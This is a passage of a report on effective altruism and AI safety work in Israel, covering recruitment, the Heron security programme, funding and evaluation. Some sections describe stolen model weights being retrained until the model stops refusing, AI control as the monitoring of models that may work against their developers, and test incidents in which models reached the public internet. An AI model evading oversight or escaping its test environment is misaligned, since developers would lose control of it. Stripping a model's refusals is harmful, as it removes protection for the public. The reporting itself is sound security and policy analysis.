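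In 2022 Ben Moshe worked with Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, on setting up a team that would use the unit's strengths to limit climate change. The unit has long been a training ground for Israel's technology industry, so the team could have given very capable young people practical work on a global problem before they chose a career. EA Israel's review says only that the plan did not come to fruition.

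Nobody has published an explanation, and the reason could have been the army's priorities, a lack of staff or a weak idea. The attempt shows that a member of a small community could get a hearing in one of the country's most selective units. The proposal wasn't about alignment, so the attempt provides much less evidence about that field.

EA Israel's narrow membership may be a more basic limit on recruitment. All of the 2021 respondents identified with Judaism, and all 13 core members who completed a longer survey were atheist, agnostic or secular. The great majority lived in central Israel, where the organisers estimated that only 40–45% of the population lives. The Technion and Ben-Gurion University are outside that area. EA Israel finds half of its followers through friends, so it will tend to keep recruiting similar people and will miss many capable engineers who are religious or Arab,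 or who live in the north or south.

### Reserve duty and cancelled plans

The war that began with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 stopped most of EA Israel's normal work. Ezra, who had succeeded Kadosh as chief executive, described the first six weeks in a personal post he wrote while serving in the reserves. The army had also called up another employee, a board member and the husbands of two other staff members. Universities had suspended the semester. EA Israel was meeting weekly online and had just held its first in-person meeting since the attack, which frequent rocket sirens had made hard to arrange.

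EA Israel had planned an EAGx, a regional effective altruism conference, for spring 2024. Its annual plan listed the event as speculative because it depended on finding the right people. In November 2023, Ezra confirmed that the group had cancelled it, along with a community retreat in December. EA Israel did not hold its first national conference until January 2026.

Other organisers had similar trouble. PyData (2024), which runs conferences for people who work with data, postponed its Tel Aviv event to November 2024. In August 2024, the investment bank Jefferies (2024) called off a technology gathering in Tel Aviv because airlines were cancelling flights and many guests' employers had changed their travel rules. However, it confirmed in the cancellation letter that a large Israeli technology conference would go ahead in September. Events that rely on foreign visitors seem to have been the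 most vulnerable. This is a particular problem for a small alignment community, which needs visiting researchers more than a large industry does.

Funding also became harder to get. Ezra wrote that the group did not receive grants it had expected because of instability in the region. EA Israel thought security was the most likely reason a funder later refused to support the January 2026 conference.

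The war also changed what people wanted to think about. Ezra found talk of global priorities less relevant and felt national loyalties much more strongly than before, although he distrusted the feeling. He had lost much of his ambition to improve the world and mostly wanted to be at home with his wife and son. He later added a note that he no longer endorsed everything in the post, so it mainly records how he felt in those weeks. If an organiser who worked on these questions full-time felt this way, newcomers were probably no easier to interest.

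In his post, Ezra also wrote that he wasn't sure effective altruists in Israel or Gaza felt that the international EA community cared about them. One reader, who lived in Israel and had served in its army, said the post repeated pro-Israel propaganda, while others defended it as a personal account. There is no sign that any Israeli lost a job or fellowship over the argument, but people who depend on foreign colleagues may have worried that they could.

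The war sets Israel apart from other countries with national effective altruism groups more than any other obstacle does, but it can't explain why recruitment was slow before October 2023. Some work continued during the war. LeVi began his alignment research in early 2024, Azulay changed fields that autumn, and MentaLeap's membership list kept growing. Individuals who needed only a laptop and a supervisor could continue more easily than organisations that needed to bring people together in person.

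### Why organisers still think Israel is promising

EA Israel argued in its 2026 funding application that Israel has an exceptional concentration of talent in AI, biotechnology and cybersecurity, and that too little of it goes to the world's most pressing problems. On this view, the shortage of Israelis in alignment is a reason to recruit there, and one good conference or career programme could reach a large share of the relevant people.

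The organisers had made a similar case in 2020, citing high interest in such a young group and their members' access to influential people. Ben Moshe's dealings with Unit 8200 are a good example of that access, but they also show that it can guarantee little.

The argument has some weaknesses. A funding application is bound to stress potential, and the same concentration of talent also allows Israeli companies to pay so much. Close networks of old army friends can lead an engineer to a start-up as easily as to a reading group. And if Yonas is right, Israel has plenty of security specialists but fewer people who combine AI research with practical experience.

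But alignment programmes don't always require that combination. MATS accepts technical researchers with no background in machine learning if they reason well and show promise. Anthropic doesn't require its fellows to have a doctorate or published papers, and it lists mathematics and cybersecurity among the backgrounds of successful fellows. Many Israelis with these skills could apply if they knew about the programmes and wanted to go.

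## Can cybersecurity be a way into AI safety work?

Some AI safety jobs call for skills that Israeli security specialists already have. AI companies need people to protect their models from theft and to assess how much damage a model could do in a cyberattack. EA Israel and several people connected with it have been recruiting for this work since about 2024. Recruits can start without spending years studying alignment theory. But many of these jobs are ordinary commercial jobs, and it isn't obvious that they lead to other work in AI safety.

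### What security specialists can do

Training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, costs almost nothing. A company that keeps the weights to itself and offers the model over the internet can watch for misuse, block a customer or add safeguards. If someone steals the weights, the company can't take the copy back, and the thief can run the model in private and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

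A developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to release, but someone who steals the weights can ignore that decision. Many other safety measures therefore depend on keeping the weights secure. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states.

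Developers also want to know before a release whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. Testers give the model simulated targets and see how far it gets. If it does well, the developer can restrict access or delay the release. Building realistic targets and judging whether a model succeeded by luck takes experience with real attacks. Tests also stop being informative once models score too well on them. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for the largest AI developers, wrote in November 2025 that this was beginning to happen with even the most complicated tests.

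Security work is closest to alignment research in a field called AI control. Its researchers assume that a model might be working against its developer, and look for ways to limit and monitor it so that it can't do serious harm. Security specialists already think this way about employees and software they can't fully trust. But controlling a model doesn't improve its goals, so this work can only give alignment researchers more time.

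Israel may have fewer suitable people than the size of its security industry suggests. In August 2026, Calcalist quoted an estimate that only about 5% of research and development staff at a typical security company know in depth how attackers break into systems, and that the rest are software developers.

### EA Israel's pilot, and what became of it

Open Philanthropy lists its $139,228 grant for EA Israel's information security pilot under May 2024. The pilot was almost certainly Heron, which started around then with Open Philanthropy's support. EA Israel advertised an evening course, which would have let participants keep their jobs.

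Neither the grant page nor the advertisement gives the number of participants, the dropout rate or what anyone did afterwards. The grant was about 26 times the cost of the mental health career programme at Tel Aviv University, so it probably paid for staff and perhaps for more than one round of the course. Without the number of graduates, it is impossible to calculate the cost per career change, if there were any.

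Heron continued after the pilot. By December 2025 it was called the Heron AI Security Initiative, and its director was Ezra Hausdorff, who appears to be the Ezra who ran EA Israel when the war began. Its head of cyber, Nitzan Shulman, had worked in malware analysis and vulnerability research.

Heron had also started a more ambitious programme. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's AI-generated summary, *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, describes four months of research in small teams with expert advisers. Fellows need a strong background in security or cryptography but no AI experience. They work remotely for 8 to 30 hours a week and can use shared workspaces in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco. Each team should produce publishable results, an open-source prototype or a technical report. The application form asks candidates to rank three projects and describes the fellowship as "powered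 by" Apart Research, which ran the interpretability hackathon.

Heron pays fellows $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. Anthropic's AI security fellowship, which also lasts four months but is full-time, pays $3,850 a week, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Security Fellow*. Few people could live on Heron's payments, but an engineer who spends one day a week on the fellowship doesn't have to, and so avoids much of the pay cut involved in moving into alignment.

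The new format should also make Heron easier to judge, since outsiders can assess a technical report more easily than an evening discussion. But a remote fellowship with three hubs will presumably recruit many people outside Israel, so readers can infer less about the Israeli community from its total number of fellows than they could have from the pilot's.

### The Tel Aviv AI Security Forum

Heron's largest public event in Israel was the Tel Aviv AI Security Forum, a one-day meeting at Tel Aviv University on 10 December 2025. Hausdorff organised it with Shanni Gurkevitch, Eli Parkes and Caleb Parikh, who founded the AI Security Forum and had already held an event in Las Vegas that year. Heron ran it jointly with the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants for AI safety work, and in partnership with the university's annual CyberWeek.

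The organisers planned for about 200 people, who had to apply for a place. They also prepared an answer about whether it was safe to travel to Israel. Holding the forum during CyberWeek let them reach specialists who were already on campus. Tel Aviv University's *Two weeks of Life-Changing, Life-Saving Tech* (2025) gives a combined attendance of 8,500 for that month's conferences on AI, cybersecurity and defence technology. The forum was much smaller, but it was about ten times the size of ALTER's session with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

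Its themes included the security of model weights, tests of models' cyber abilities, attacks on AI systems, the AI supply chain, AI control, and hardware-enabled governance, which means using features of computer chips to check or enforce rules about AI.

The final programme listed 20 speakers. Three came from Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and three taught at Israeli universities. One of the academics, Dana Drachsler Cohen of the Technion, uses formal methods to prove mathematically that neural networks have certain properties. Another speaker, Itay Yona of MentaLeap, had shared a best-paper award at a leading machine-learning conference for research on how much outsiders can learn about a model its owner keeps private. His biography in the AI Security Forum's *Speakers* mentions a research community of over 300 scholars, presumably MentaLeap, although his funding appeal that year listed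 more than 500 members.

Funders also attended. Abbey Chaver works on security and AI at Coefficient Giving, and Ross Matican invests in young AI security companies at Halcyon Ventures, which helped pay for the dinner. An engineer with an idea could have met a grantmaker, an investor and a possible employer in one day.

An earlier list of sessions gave more space to the dangers that concern alignment researchers. It included one talk on how people might lose control of AI and another on preventing "rogue internal deployments", in which an AI system or a person secretly runs a model inside the company that built it. Neither speaker was on the final list. Others may have covered the same subjects, since AI control remained a theme, but the final list leaned towards companies, investors and conventional security research.

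### From EA Israel to RAND and Irregular

Several of the forum's speakers and advisers have moved between security and AI safety, though only some have a documented connection with the Israeli groups.

| Person | Earlier work | Later work | Connection with the Israeli groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sella Nevo | Led a humanitarian AI team at Google | Directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Co-founded EA Israel |
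| Dan Lahav | AI research at IBM | Chief executive of Irregular | Teaches *Making a Difference* with Sella Nevo |
| Omer Nevo | Google's research department | Chief technology officer of Irregular | Spoke at the forum |
| Asher Brass | Unit 8200, then security for medical devices | Policy on computing power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Co-founded Heron; fellow at ALTER |
| Yogev Bar-On | AI security policy at RAND | Runs Attestable, an AI security start-up | Spoke at the forum |

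Sella Nevo's career is the clearest link between effective altruism in Israel and AI security. He and Bar-On both helped write *Securing AI Model Weights*. But Nevo was already teaching information security at Tel Aviv University around the time he helped start EA Israel, so his expertise didn't come from the group, though the group may have influenced which problem he applied it to.

Omer Nevo's connection with the community is much less certain. Neither his biography for the forum nor Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) mentions EA Israel or any family relationship with Sella. Globes reports that he met Lahav at debating championships. Lahav has a firmer link to the community through the online course, and has advised the AI Security Forum.

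Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, in 2023, the year before the grant for EA Israel's pilot. The company therefore can't be a result of the pilot, but it gives later recruits somewhere to work. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Expression of Interest* lists jobs at Irregular in Tel Aviv and San Francisco and classes them as having a direct impact on an important problem.

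Irregular tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, often before the models are released. It raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. A year later, Omer Nevo told Globes that it had 50 employees, which makes it far larger than EA Israel, ALTER or CoRAL.

### When Irregular's tests reached the internet

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached the public internet during tests in Irregular's environment, which was supposed to be closed. According to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* (2026), most of the incidents caused no damage. Google's models stopped attacking a website they had entered after recognising that it was real.

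Globes described the models as breaking out. Irregular disputed this, telling CNBC that the first three incidents "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". It accepted part of the blame, saying that it had set up an internet connection incorrectly and that a configuration in its customers' software had contributed. On this account, the models used an opening that people had left by mistake. They had been instructed to look for weaknesses, so their behaviour is poor evidence that they had a goal of escaping.

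The incidents still matter for safety because a company whose purpose is to find dangers before they reach the public briefly exposed outsiders to one. Experts quoted by CNBC thought that monitoring could have detected the connection in time to stop the tests.

Irregular doesn't seem to have lost business as a result. Omer Nevo said its clients wanted to work with it more closely and more people were applying for jobs. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company was negotiating an investment at more than three times its value a year earlier, though the deal was not complete. One explanation is that AI companies regarded the mistake as fixable and that few other firms can do this work. But the episode also suggests that a testing company's income may depend little on whether its own safety measures succeed.

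### Does security work help alignment or compete with it?

Recruits to security programmes need to accept less of the argument about AI risk than recruits to alignment programmes do. Shay Ben Moshe, a former army cybersecurity researcher, needed about three years to become convinced that he should work on alignment. A security engineer doesn't have to believe that AI might destroy humanity to see why powerful models should be protected from theft. But someone who never accepts the larger argument has little reason to stay when an ordinary security company offers more money.

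Israeli security start-ups raised a record $4.4 billion in 130 funding rounds in 2025, and new AI security companies attracted the most investment, according to Ynetnews' *Record $4.4B flows into Israeli cybersecurity as global VCs outpace locals*. A founder can build a company around AI security because it has customers. Some investors also want this work to serve a wider purpose. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists secure computing for AI and the protection of model weights among the projects that Halcyon would like people to start.

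However, much of "AI security" has little to do with catastrophic risk. A start-up that stops customers from tricking a bank's chatbot may be useful and profitable, and it will probably find buyers more easily than one that protects model weights from a hostile state. A programme could therefore place all its graduates in AI security jobs without adding anyone to the work its funder meant to support.

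AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, and might hire these specialists without help from a charity. But a company bears only part of the harm if criminals or a hostile state steal its model, so it is likely to spend less on protection than would be best for everyone else. Charities therefore have a reason to concentrate on jobs that companies are less likely to pay for, such as independent testing, standards and advice to governments. Irregular also works with governments, but it mainly tests models for the companies that make them. It depends on those companies' cooperation and might hesitate to publish a damaging result.

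Whether security takes people away from alignment depends on what they would have done otherwise. Alignment loses nothing if a recruit would have spent the next five years improving a firewall, but it would lose out if someone like Ben Moshe joined a security start-up just as he was becoming interested in alignment. Few Israelis were moving into alignment before Heron existed, so most of Heron's recruits probably came from ordinary security work. The risk is greater for people who combine security experience with strong mathematics, because they are in demand in both fields.

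The same skills can serve attackers. In December 2025 Irregular reported that its system for testing models had found three previously unknown flaws in real software. The company disclosed them and the developers fixed them, but a criminal or an intelligence agency could have kept such discoveries for its own use. Heron adds less to this danger than a course for beginners would, since its participants already know how attacks work. But it may teach them how much more they could do with AI, and some will later work for employers whose aims have nothing to do with safety.

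Another approach is to teach security to people who already work on AI safety. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (2025) advertised a four-week course in London with all expenses paid. Its students had already chosen AI safety, so there was less risk that they would drift into ordinary security jobs. Israel has thousands of security professionals but too few AI safety researchers to fill many such courses.

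### What would show that recruits stay in AI safety?

Heron would need to follow the same people for several years. One year is too short, because a fellow might spend it finishing a paper or looking for a job. Two or three years after each round, Heron could ask every participant, including those who dropped out, what they now work on. It would have to look beyond job titles to separate work on model weights, dangerous capabilities, AI control and alignment from general commercial security.

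It would also need evidence of what participants would have done without the programme. The fellowship's application form asks for a CV, the reasons for applying and the hours available, but not what applicants will do if Heron rejects them or whether they already plan to work on AI safety. Adding those two questions would be a useful start.

Applicants who narrowly missed a place would make a reasonable comparison group. Suppose that two years later 8 of 20 fellows and 6 of 20 rejected applicants worked in AI safety. Heron could truthfully report that 40% of its fellows had entered the field, but the groups would differ by only two people, which could easily be due to chance. Heron would have to combine results from several rounds to draw a firm conclusion.

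Asher Brass moved from security to AI policy, the kind of move Heron hopes for. But he helped found Heron and did not make the move through it, so his career shows only that a security specialist can move into wider safety work.

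## Who pays, and what does reliance on foreign funders do?

Nearly all the money these groups have disclosed comes from abroad, including the $139,228 that Open Philanthropy gave for the security pilot. CEA pays for almost everything EA Israel does. EA Israel's budget is about $220,000 a year, though its 2026 application on Manifund, a public fundraising website, misprints this as "$220,000k".

ALTER's largest known donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose advisers recommend grants for him to make. He also funded grants through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. ALTER and MentaLeap have also received money from EA Funds, which collects donations and passes them on. It runs the EA Infrastructure Fund, for building the movement, and the Long-Term Future Fund, for reducing catastrophic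 risks.

| Recipient | Funder | Purpose | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Israel | CEA | Staff and running costs | Most of about $220,000 a year | 2026 |
| EA Israel | FTX Future Fund | Two programmes with the nonprofit LEAD | No amount given; never paid | 2022 |
| EA Israel | EA Infrastructure Fund and a private Israeli donor | Pilot of Maximum Impact | No amount given | 2022–23 |
| EA Israel | Open Philanthropy | Security pilot | $139,228 | May 2024 |
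| ALTER | EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | Mainly start-up costs and David Manheim's first six months' salary | Over $150,000 | By May 2024 |
| ALTER | FTX Future Fund | Most operations for 18 months, and a researcher | $320,000, mostly returned | 2022 |
| ALTER | Tallinn, through SFF | General support | $400,000 | 2022 |
| ALTER | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | General support | $339,900 | 2023 |
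| ALTER | Tallinn, through SFF | General support | $82,000 | 2025 |
| ALTER | Coefficient Giving and SFF | Basic budget | No amount given | Tentatively to the end of 2028 |
| CoRAL | Tallinn, through SFF | General support | $140,000 | 2025 |
| CoRAL | AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy | Vanessa Kosoy's salary and her team | No amount given | To about the end of 2027 |
| MentaLeap | Long-Term Future Fund | Travel, events and early research | $40,000 | July 2023 |

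Tallinn's amounts are recommendations, and a few such grants fall through. Sources also give different amounts for his first two grants to ALTER. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) announced $400,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $339,900 through Lightspeed. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, which Manheim last edited in May 2024, gives $423,000 from SFF and $316,900 from Lightspeed. Both pairs total $739,900. Lightspeed awarded its grant in two parts, and the forum page seems to include the second part, $23,000, in the SFF figure. The page also describes the Lightspeed money as meant for learning-theoretic AI, Kosoy's field, so "general support" may be too broad a label.

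The date of MentaLeap's grant comes from Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies the EA Funds database. Yona wrote in 2025 that the $40,000 had supported the group for 18 months, so MentaLeap probably began spending it some time after the grant decision. The grant works out to about $2,200 a month.

### Fewer donors than it seems

Much of this money comes from two sources. Tallinn accounts for $961,900 in grants and pledges to ALTER and CoRAL, and he also supports organisations that fund the other groups. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had received $675,000 from him. In 2023, the year it funded MentaLeap, the fund was due to get about $760,000 more. In 2025 SFF's advisers recommended $117,000 for CEA.

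The other source is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its grants database includes general support for CEA in 2024 and $1.45 million towards making CEA an independent organisation. Open Philanthropy has also given the EA Infrastructure Fund money to pass on, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*.

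If Coefficient Giving stopped supporting CEA, EA Israel could lose much of its income through no fault of its own. CoRAL is a little better protected because some of its money comes from the British government, through AISI and the high-risk research agency ARIA.

The Israeli groups depend on funders that give them only a small share of their money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended funding, about 0.6% of it for ALTER and CoRAL combined. It also lists $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub but nothing for a similar centre in Israel, though perhaps none applied.

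Tallinn's support for ALTER has also been uneven. After the large grants of 2022 and 2023, neither ALTER nor CoRAL appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). ALTER's 2025 grant was about a fifth of what it received in 2022. In mid-2026 ALTER expected to cover its basic budget until the end of 2028, but still had to finalise some of the grants. It didn't have enough money for the extra staff it wanted to work on AI policy and the overlap between AI and biosecurity.

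### How the grants work

CEA's community-building grants pay organisers' salaries and a local group's running costs. The group submits a plan and a budget, which CEA weighs along with the group's record. EA Israel can therefore choose its own mix of courses, advice and events, but it has to persuade CEA again when each grant ends. If CEA cut EA Israel's budget by a quarter, the group would lose $55,000, more than half of what it now spends per full-time post.

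Each SFF adviser estimates how valuable the first dollars to an organisation would be, and how quickly that value falls as the organisation gets more. The advisers discuss their estimates, software turns them into proposed grants, and Tallinn decides how far to trust each adviser. SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one adviser is excited about, even if the others aren't. This helps unusual organisations, but it can leave them dependent on very few people. In 2025 the advisers worked in three panels, and ALTER's whole $82,000 came from a three-person panel that focused on freedom. The six-person main panel recommended nothing for ALTER.

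ALTER received $60,000 of that sum as a fast grant before the round ended. The other $22,000 was a matching grant, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lets applicants propose their own matching rate. Suppose ALTER's rate is one to one and an Israeli donor gives $12,000. Tallinn adds $12,000, and $10,000 of the pledge remains. If ALTER raises only $6,000 in the next quarter, it can't claim anything for that quarter, because the fund requires a claim of at least $10,000. At a rate of two to one, ALTER would need only $11,000 in donations to claim the full $22,000.

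SFF wants these pledges to bring in new donors and make organisations more independent, so it gives extra weight to applicants who ask for them. Money from Tallinn or from an organisation he funds does not count, which would probably rule out a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. However, SFF does count a gift that the donor had already planned, if it arrives in time, so a pledge can be matched without attracting any new money.

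Fiscal sponsorship is for people who have a grant but no legal organisation to receive it. A registered nonprofit receives the money, keeps the accounts, pays the bills and accepts legal responsibility, often for a fee. Ashgro, an American nonprofit, does this for CoRAL's SFF grant. In 2022 EA Israel did it for its student groups and for Israelis with grants from EA funders. It could also formally employ grantees, so that someone with a foreign grant could draw an ordinary Israeli salary. Some of the money in EA Israel's accounts may therefore pay for other people's projects.

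### When FTX failed

FTX's Future Fund started making grants in early 2022 and quickly became one of the movement's largest funders. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. When FTX went bankrupt that November, EA Israel had signed a contract with the fund but had not yet received any money.

EA Israel therefore had nothing to return, but it had to freeze two programmes it had planned with LEAD, an Israeli nonprofit that trains social leaders. One would have helped EA Israel's members start projects. The other would have introduced successful social entrepreneurs to effective altruism, in the hope that they would start new initiatives. EA Israel called this a missed opportunity with no serious further consequences, and looked for another funder.

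The collapse was more dangerous for ALTER, which already had FTX's money in its account. The grant was about as large as ALTER's annual budget, according to eJewishPhilanthropy. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can try to recover money it recently gave away and use it to repay creditors. Manheim assumed ALTER would have to return the grant and treated it as lost. ALTER later returned most of it.

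Tallinn's $400,000 probably kept ALTER going. ALTER had said in its launch announcement that it planned to spend the money on future conferences and keep some in reserve for promising opportunities, but the reserve now had to cover ordinary costs as well. ALTER blamed the collapse and problems in the Israeli banking system for delays to its work over the following months.

FTX's administrators collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Effective Ventures, then CEA's parent organisation, repaid all of the roughly $26.8 million it had received from FTX. The forum post *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* explains that the two-year limit for claims against grant recipients passed in November 2024. ALTER had returned most of its grant by then. A nonprofit that held on to its grant might have been able to keep it, but would have spent two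 years not knowing whether it could safely use the money.

Some of EA Israel's partners and members also lost money they had received or expected. EA Israel couldn't replace the money, so it offered other kinds of help. It revived its board, which began meeting quarterly, and updated its financial systems to make sure it had enough money in reserve.

More Israelis had now heard of effective altruism, but often because of a fraud. EA Israel took advice, followed the local news and decided to keep a low profile until the story died down. This was understandable, but it can't have helped a group that was trying to double its Facebook following and attract donors from outside the movement.

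### Do funders set the priorities?

Funders affect how much the groups can do. In 2023, for example, EA Israel expected far fewer of its members to attend the movement's international conferences, because the Centre for Effective Altruism would no longer pay for travel.

It is harder to tell whether funders change what the groups consider important. The best evidence that they do is Heron, which began with a grant for information security and grew into a separate programme. SFF also gives applicants a strong reason to propose work on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) reports that about $29 million of SFF's 2025 recommendations, or 86%, went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity.

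ALTER is a less clear example. AI policy had already become its main concern by the end of 2024, and the $82,000 recommended for it through SFF in 2025 was for general support, so ALTER could choose how to spend it.

In other cases the idea clearly came before the funders. Kosoy published her research programme five years before the British government created AISI. CEA's money hasn't turned EA Israel into an AI organisation, and the EA Infrastructure Fund helped pay for the group's evaluations of Israeli charities. ALTER still campaigns for iodised salt, a public health measure unrelated to AI.

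Funders may not need to give instructions, because they can choose groups that already agree with them. The organisers and grantmakers belong to the same movement and read many of the same arguments. The Israeli groups' leadership also overlaps. At the end of 2023, for example, ALTER's board included Gidon Kadosh, EA Israel's first chief executive.

Rejected applications would be better evidence of funders' influence than successful ones. If ALTER asked for money for five Israeli researchers and one standards specialist, and funders paid only for the specialist, ALTER would become a standards organisation without changing its views. Something like this seems to have happened, since ALTER lacked money for promising researchers while its policy work continued. The funders probably didn't change ALTER's beliefs, but they strongly influenced which of its plans it could carry out.

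Foreign funding also exposes EA Israel to changes in the exchange rate. The group states its budget in dollars but pays most of its costs in shekels. In October 2023 a dollar bought about four shekels, so $220,000 was worth about 880,000 shekels. At the 2026 rate of about three shekels, it is worth about 660,000, a quarter less. EA Israel probably also lost some foreign grants because of the war.

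### Looking for donors in Israel

EA Israel has wanted a wider range of donors since at least early 2023, mainly so that another collapse like FTX's would do less damage. It also wanted money with a lower "opportunity cost", meaning money that would otherwise have done less good. If CEA didn't fund EA Israel, it would probably fund another effective altruism group instead. By the movement's standards, that would do more good than a new museum wing, which another donor might otherwise have funded.

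To appeal to such donors, EA Israel tried to explain its work in terms that people outside the movement would understand, without becoming mainstream or giving up what made effective altruism distinctive. Its new tax status also allowed it to pass on donations to recommended charities, and donors could get 35% of their gift back as a tax rebate. EA Israel's goal for 2023 was to raise 500,000 shekels that charities would not otherwise have received. None of this money was for its own salaries.

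Maximum Impact attracted the most local interest. A private Israeli donor helped pay for the pilot, and Israeli and Jewish donors, including foundations, asked about supporting the programme or using its results. A foundation that already gives to Israeli charities can easily see the use of a study comparing them. It may be less willing to pay for career advice that could lead a programmer to move to Berkeley, or for mathematical research on AI agents.

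Despite these efforts, CEA was still paying for almost everything at EA Israel in 2026. EA Israel also worried that relying on sponsors from outside effective altruism to fill a gap in its next conference budget could compromise its independence. A sponsor might well ask for a speaker or a friendlier programme. But EA Israel did not mention a similar risk from CEA, which has much more power over it than any conference sponsor. EA Israel may be less likely to notice pressure from a funder that shares its views.

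### Too close to AI companies?

The debate about the movement's money turned to the AI industry in November 2026, when Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wanted humanists to take the lead instead.

Two months earlier, Shyam Sankar had made nearly the opposite complaint in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), accusing effective altruists of using their money and ideas to restrict public access to AI. Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and companies, so he has a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. The Trump administration has also attacked the movement for promoting fears of AI "doom". Critics see this as a distraction from growing public concern about AI,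 according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

Williams and Sankar could both be partly right, because a movement can be close to one AI company and still want rules for the whole industry. Sankar also objected to "overlapping institutions and fortunes", a phrase that describes the Israeli groups' funding fairly well.

None of the known grants to the Israeli groups came directly from an AI company, but the groups' two largest sources of money both have a financial connection to the AI company Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. The connection may become more direct if Anthropic sells shares to the public. Torres (2026) predicted in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that a share sale would bring the movement billions of dollars.

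So far there is little sign that this connection has made the Israeli groups softer on AI companies. ALTER has argued for outside auditors, which an AI company might prefer to avoid. CoRAL's theory is too far from current products to have much commercial use. Williams's criticism applies better to Heron, which needs AI companies and their suppliers to hire its graduates and so may hesitate to criticise them.

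Sankar's main accusation fits ALTER best, because standards on human oversight could make some AI systems more expensive or slower to introduce. But ALTER's work on standards is very different from controlling who may use AI. EA Israel mostly runs courses and gives career advice, so neither criticism has much to do with its daily work.

EA Israel has more reason to worry about a third criticism. Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that a growing share of the movement's money goes to other effective altruists. CEA pays EA Israel to recruit and support effective altruists, which is close to what Davis describes. The article also mentions the uproar over Manifund hiring Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the FTX case. EA Israel and MentaLeap have both asked for money on Manifund.

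The objection is much weaker if those people go on to do useful work, because the money then eventually benefits people outside the movement.

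## What have these efforts achieved, and how can anyone tell?

The case for funding these groups depends on their counterfactual impact, that is, whether the people they recruit do useful work that they would not otherwise have done. Suppose ten people finish a course and six of them go to work on AI safety. If four of the six would have done so anyway, the course added two people. If those two would have made the same move three years later, it added six years of work in total. The gain is smaller still if an employer turned away an equally good candidate to hire one of them.

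Nobody can observe what would have happened without these efforts, so organisers rely on evidence that is easier to collect. Attendance figures show only that people came. Survey respondents have to guess what they would have done otherwise, often just after an enjoyable event, when they may be hopeful about their plans and polite to their hosts. People who disliked the event are also less likely to respond.

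Even with better questions, small numbers would be a problem. Suppose 1% of the people who want to attend a conference would move into AI safety within a few years without attending, and attending doubles their chance. To have a good chance of detecting that effect, a researcher would need to admit more than 2,000 applicants at random and turn away as many. No Israeli group works on that scale, so individual cases matter more than percentages, though organisers may remember only the successes.

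### The Impact Summit of January 2026

EA Israel's first national conference, the Impact Summit, is its best-documented recent event. It drew 220 people, and 23 partner organisations and ten volunteers took part. EA Israel says half of the audience was already involved in effective altruism or very familiar with it, and half was new or fairly new to it. Attracting about 110 people who were new or fairly new to it in one day is a good result for a group that struggles to reach people outside its members' social circles.

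Only 51 people, or 23% of attendees, answered the survey after the summit. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.1 out of 10. About three-quarters had made at least one strong connection, and 55.1% expected the summit to affect their careers. That percentage matches 27 out of 49 people, so two respondents probably skipped the question.

Those 27 people were 12% of everyone who attended. The true share who expected an effect could be anywhere from 12%, if nobody else did, to about 90%, if everyone who didn't answer did. It is probably much nearer 12%, since people who had changed their plans had more reason to reply, but there is no way to confirm this from the survey. An "effect" could also range from a new career to knowing one more website to check for jobs.

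EA Israel also doesn't take such forecasts at face value. For the next summit, it aims for at least 200 attendees, with at least half of respondents expecting an effect on their careers. But within a year it expects only one or two people to start a new job, found an organisation or begin a degree in a priority field, with the summit as a meaningful cause. It also hopes for five to ten smaller steps, such as finishing a course or applying for a grant. If half of 200 attendees expected an effect, that would be one or two substantial changes for every 100 people who expected one.

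The individual results from 2026 are more informative than the percentages:

- A computer science engineer switched to sustainable development and won a place on a master's course.
- A lawyer who handles class actions heard about biosecurity for the first time and began helping to build a case for regulating synthetic biology in Israel.
- Two newcomers joined EA Israel's Impactful Career Program.
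- An existing member began volunteering on a model that predicts where disease-carrying mosquitoes live.
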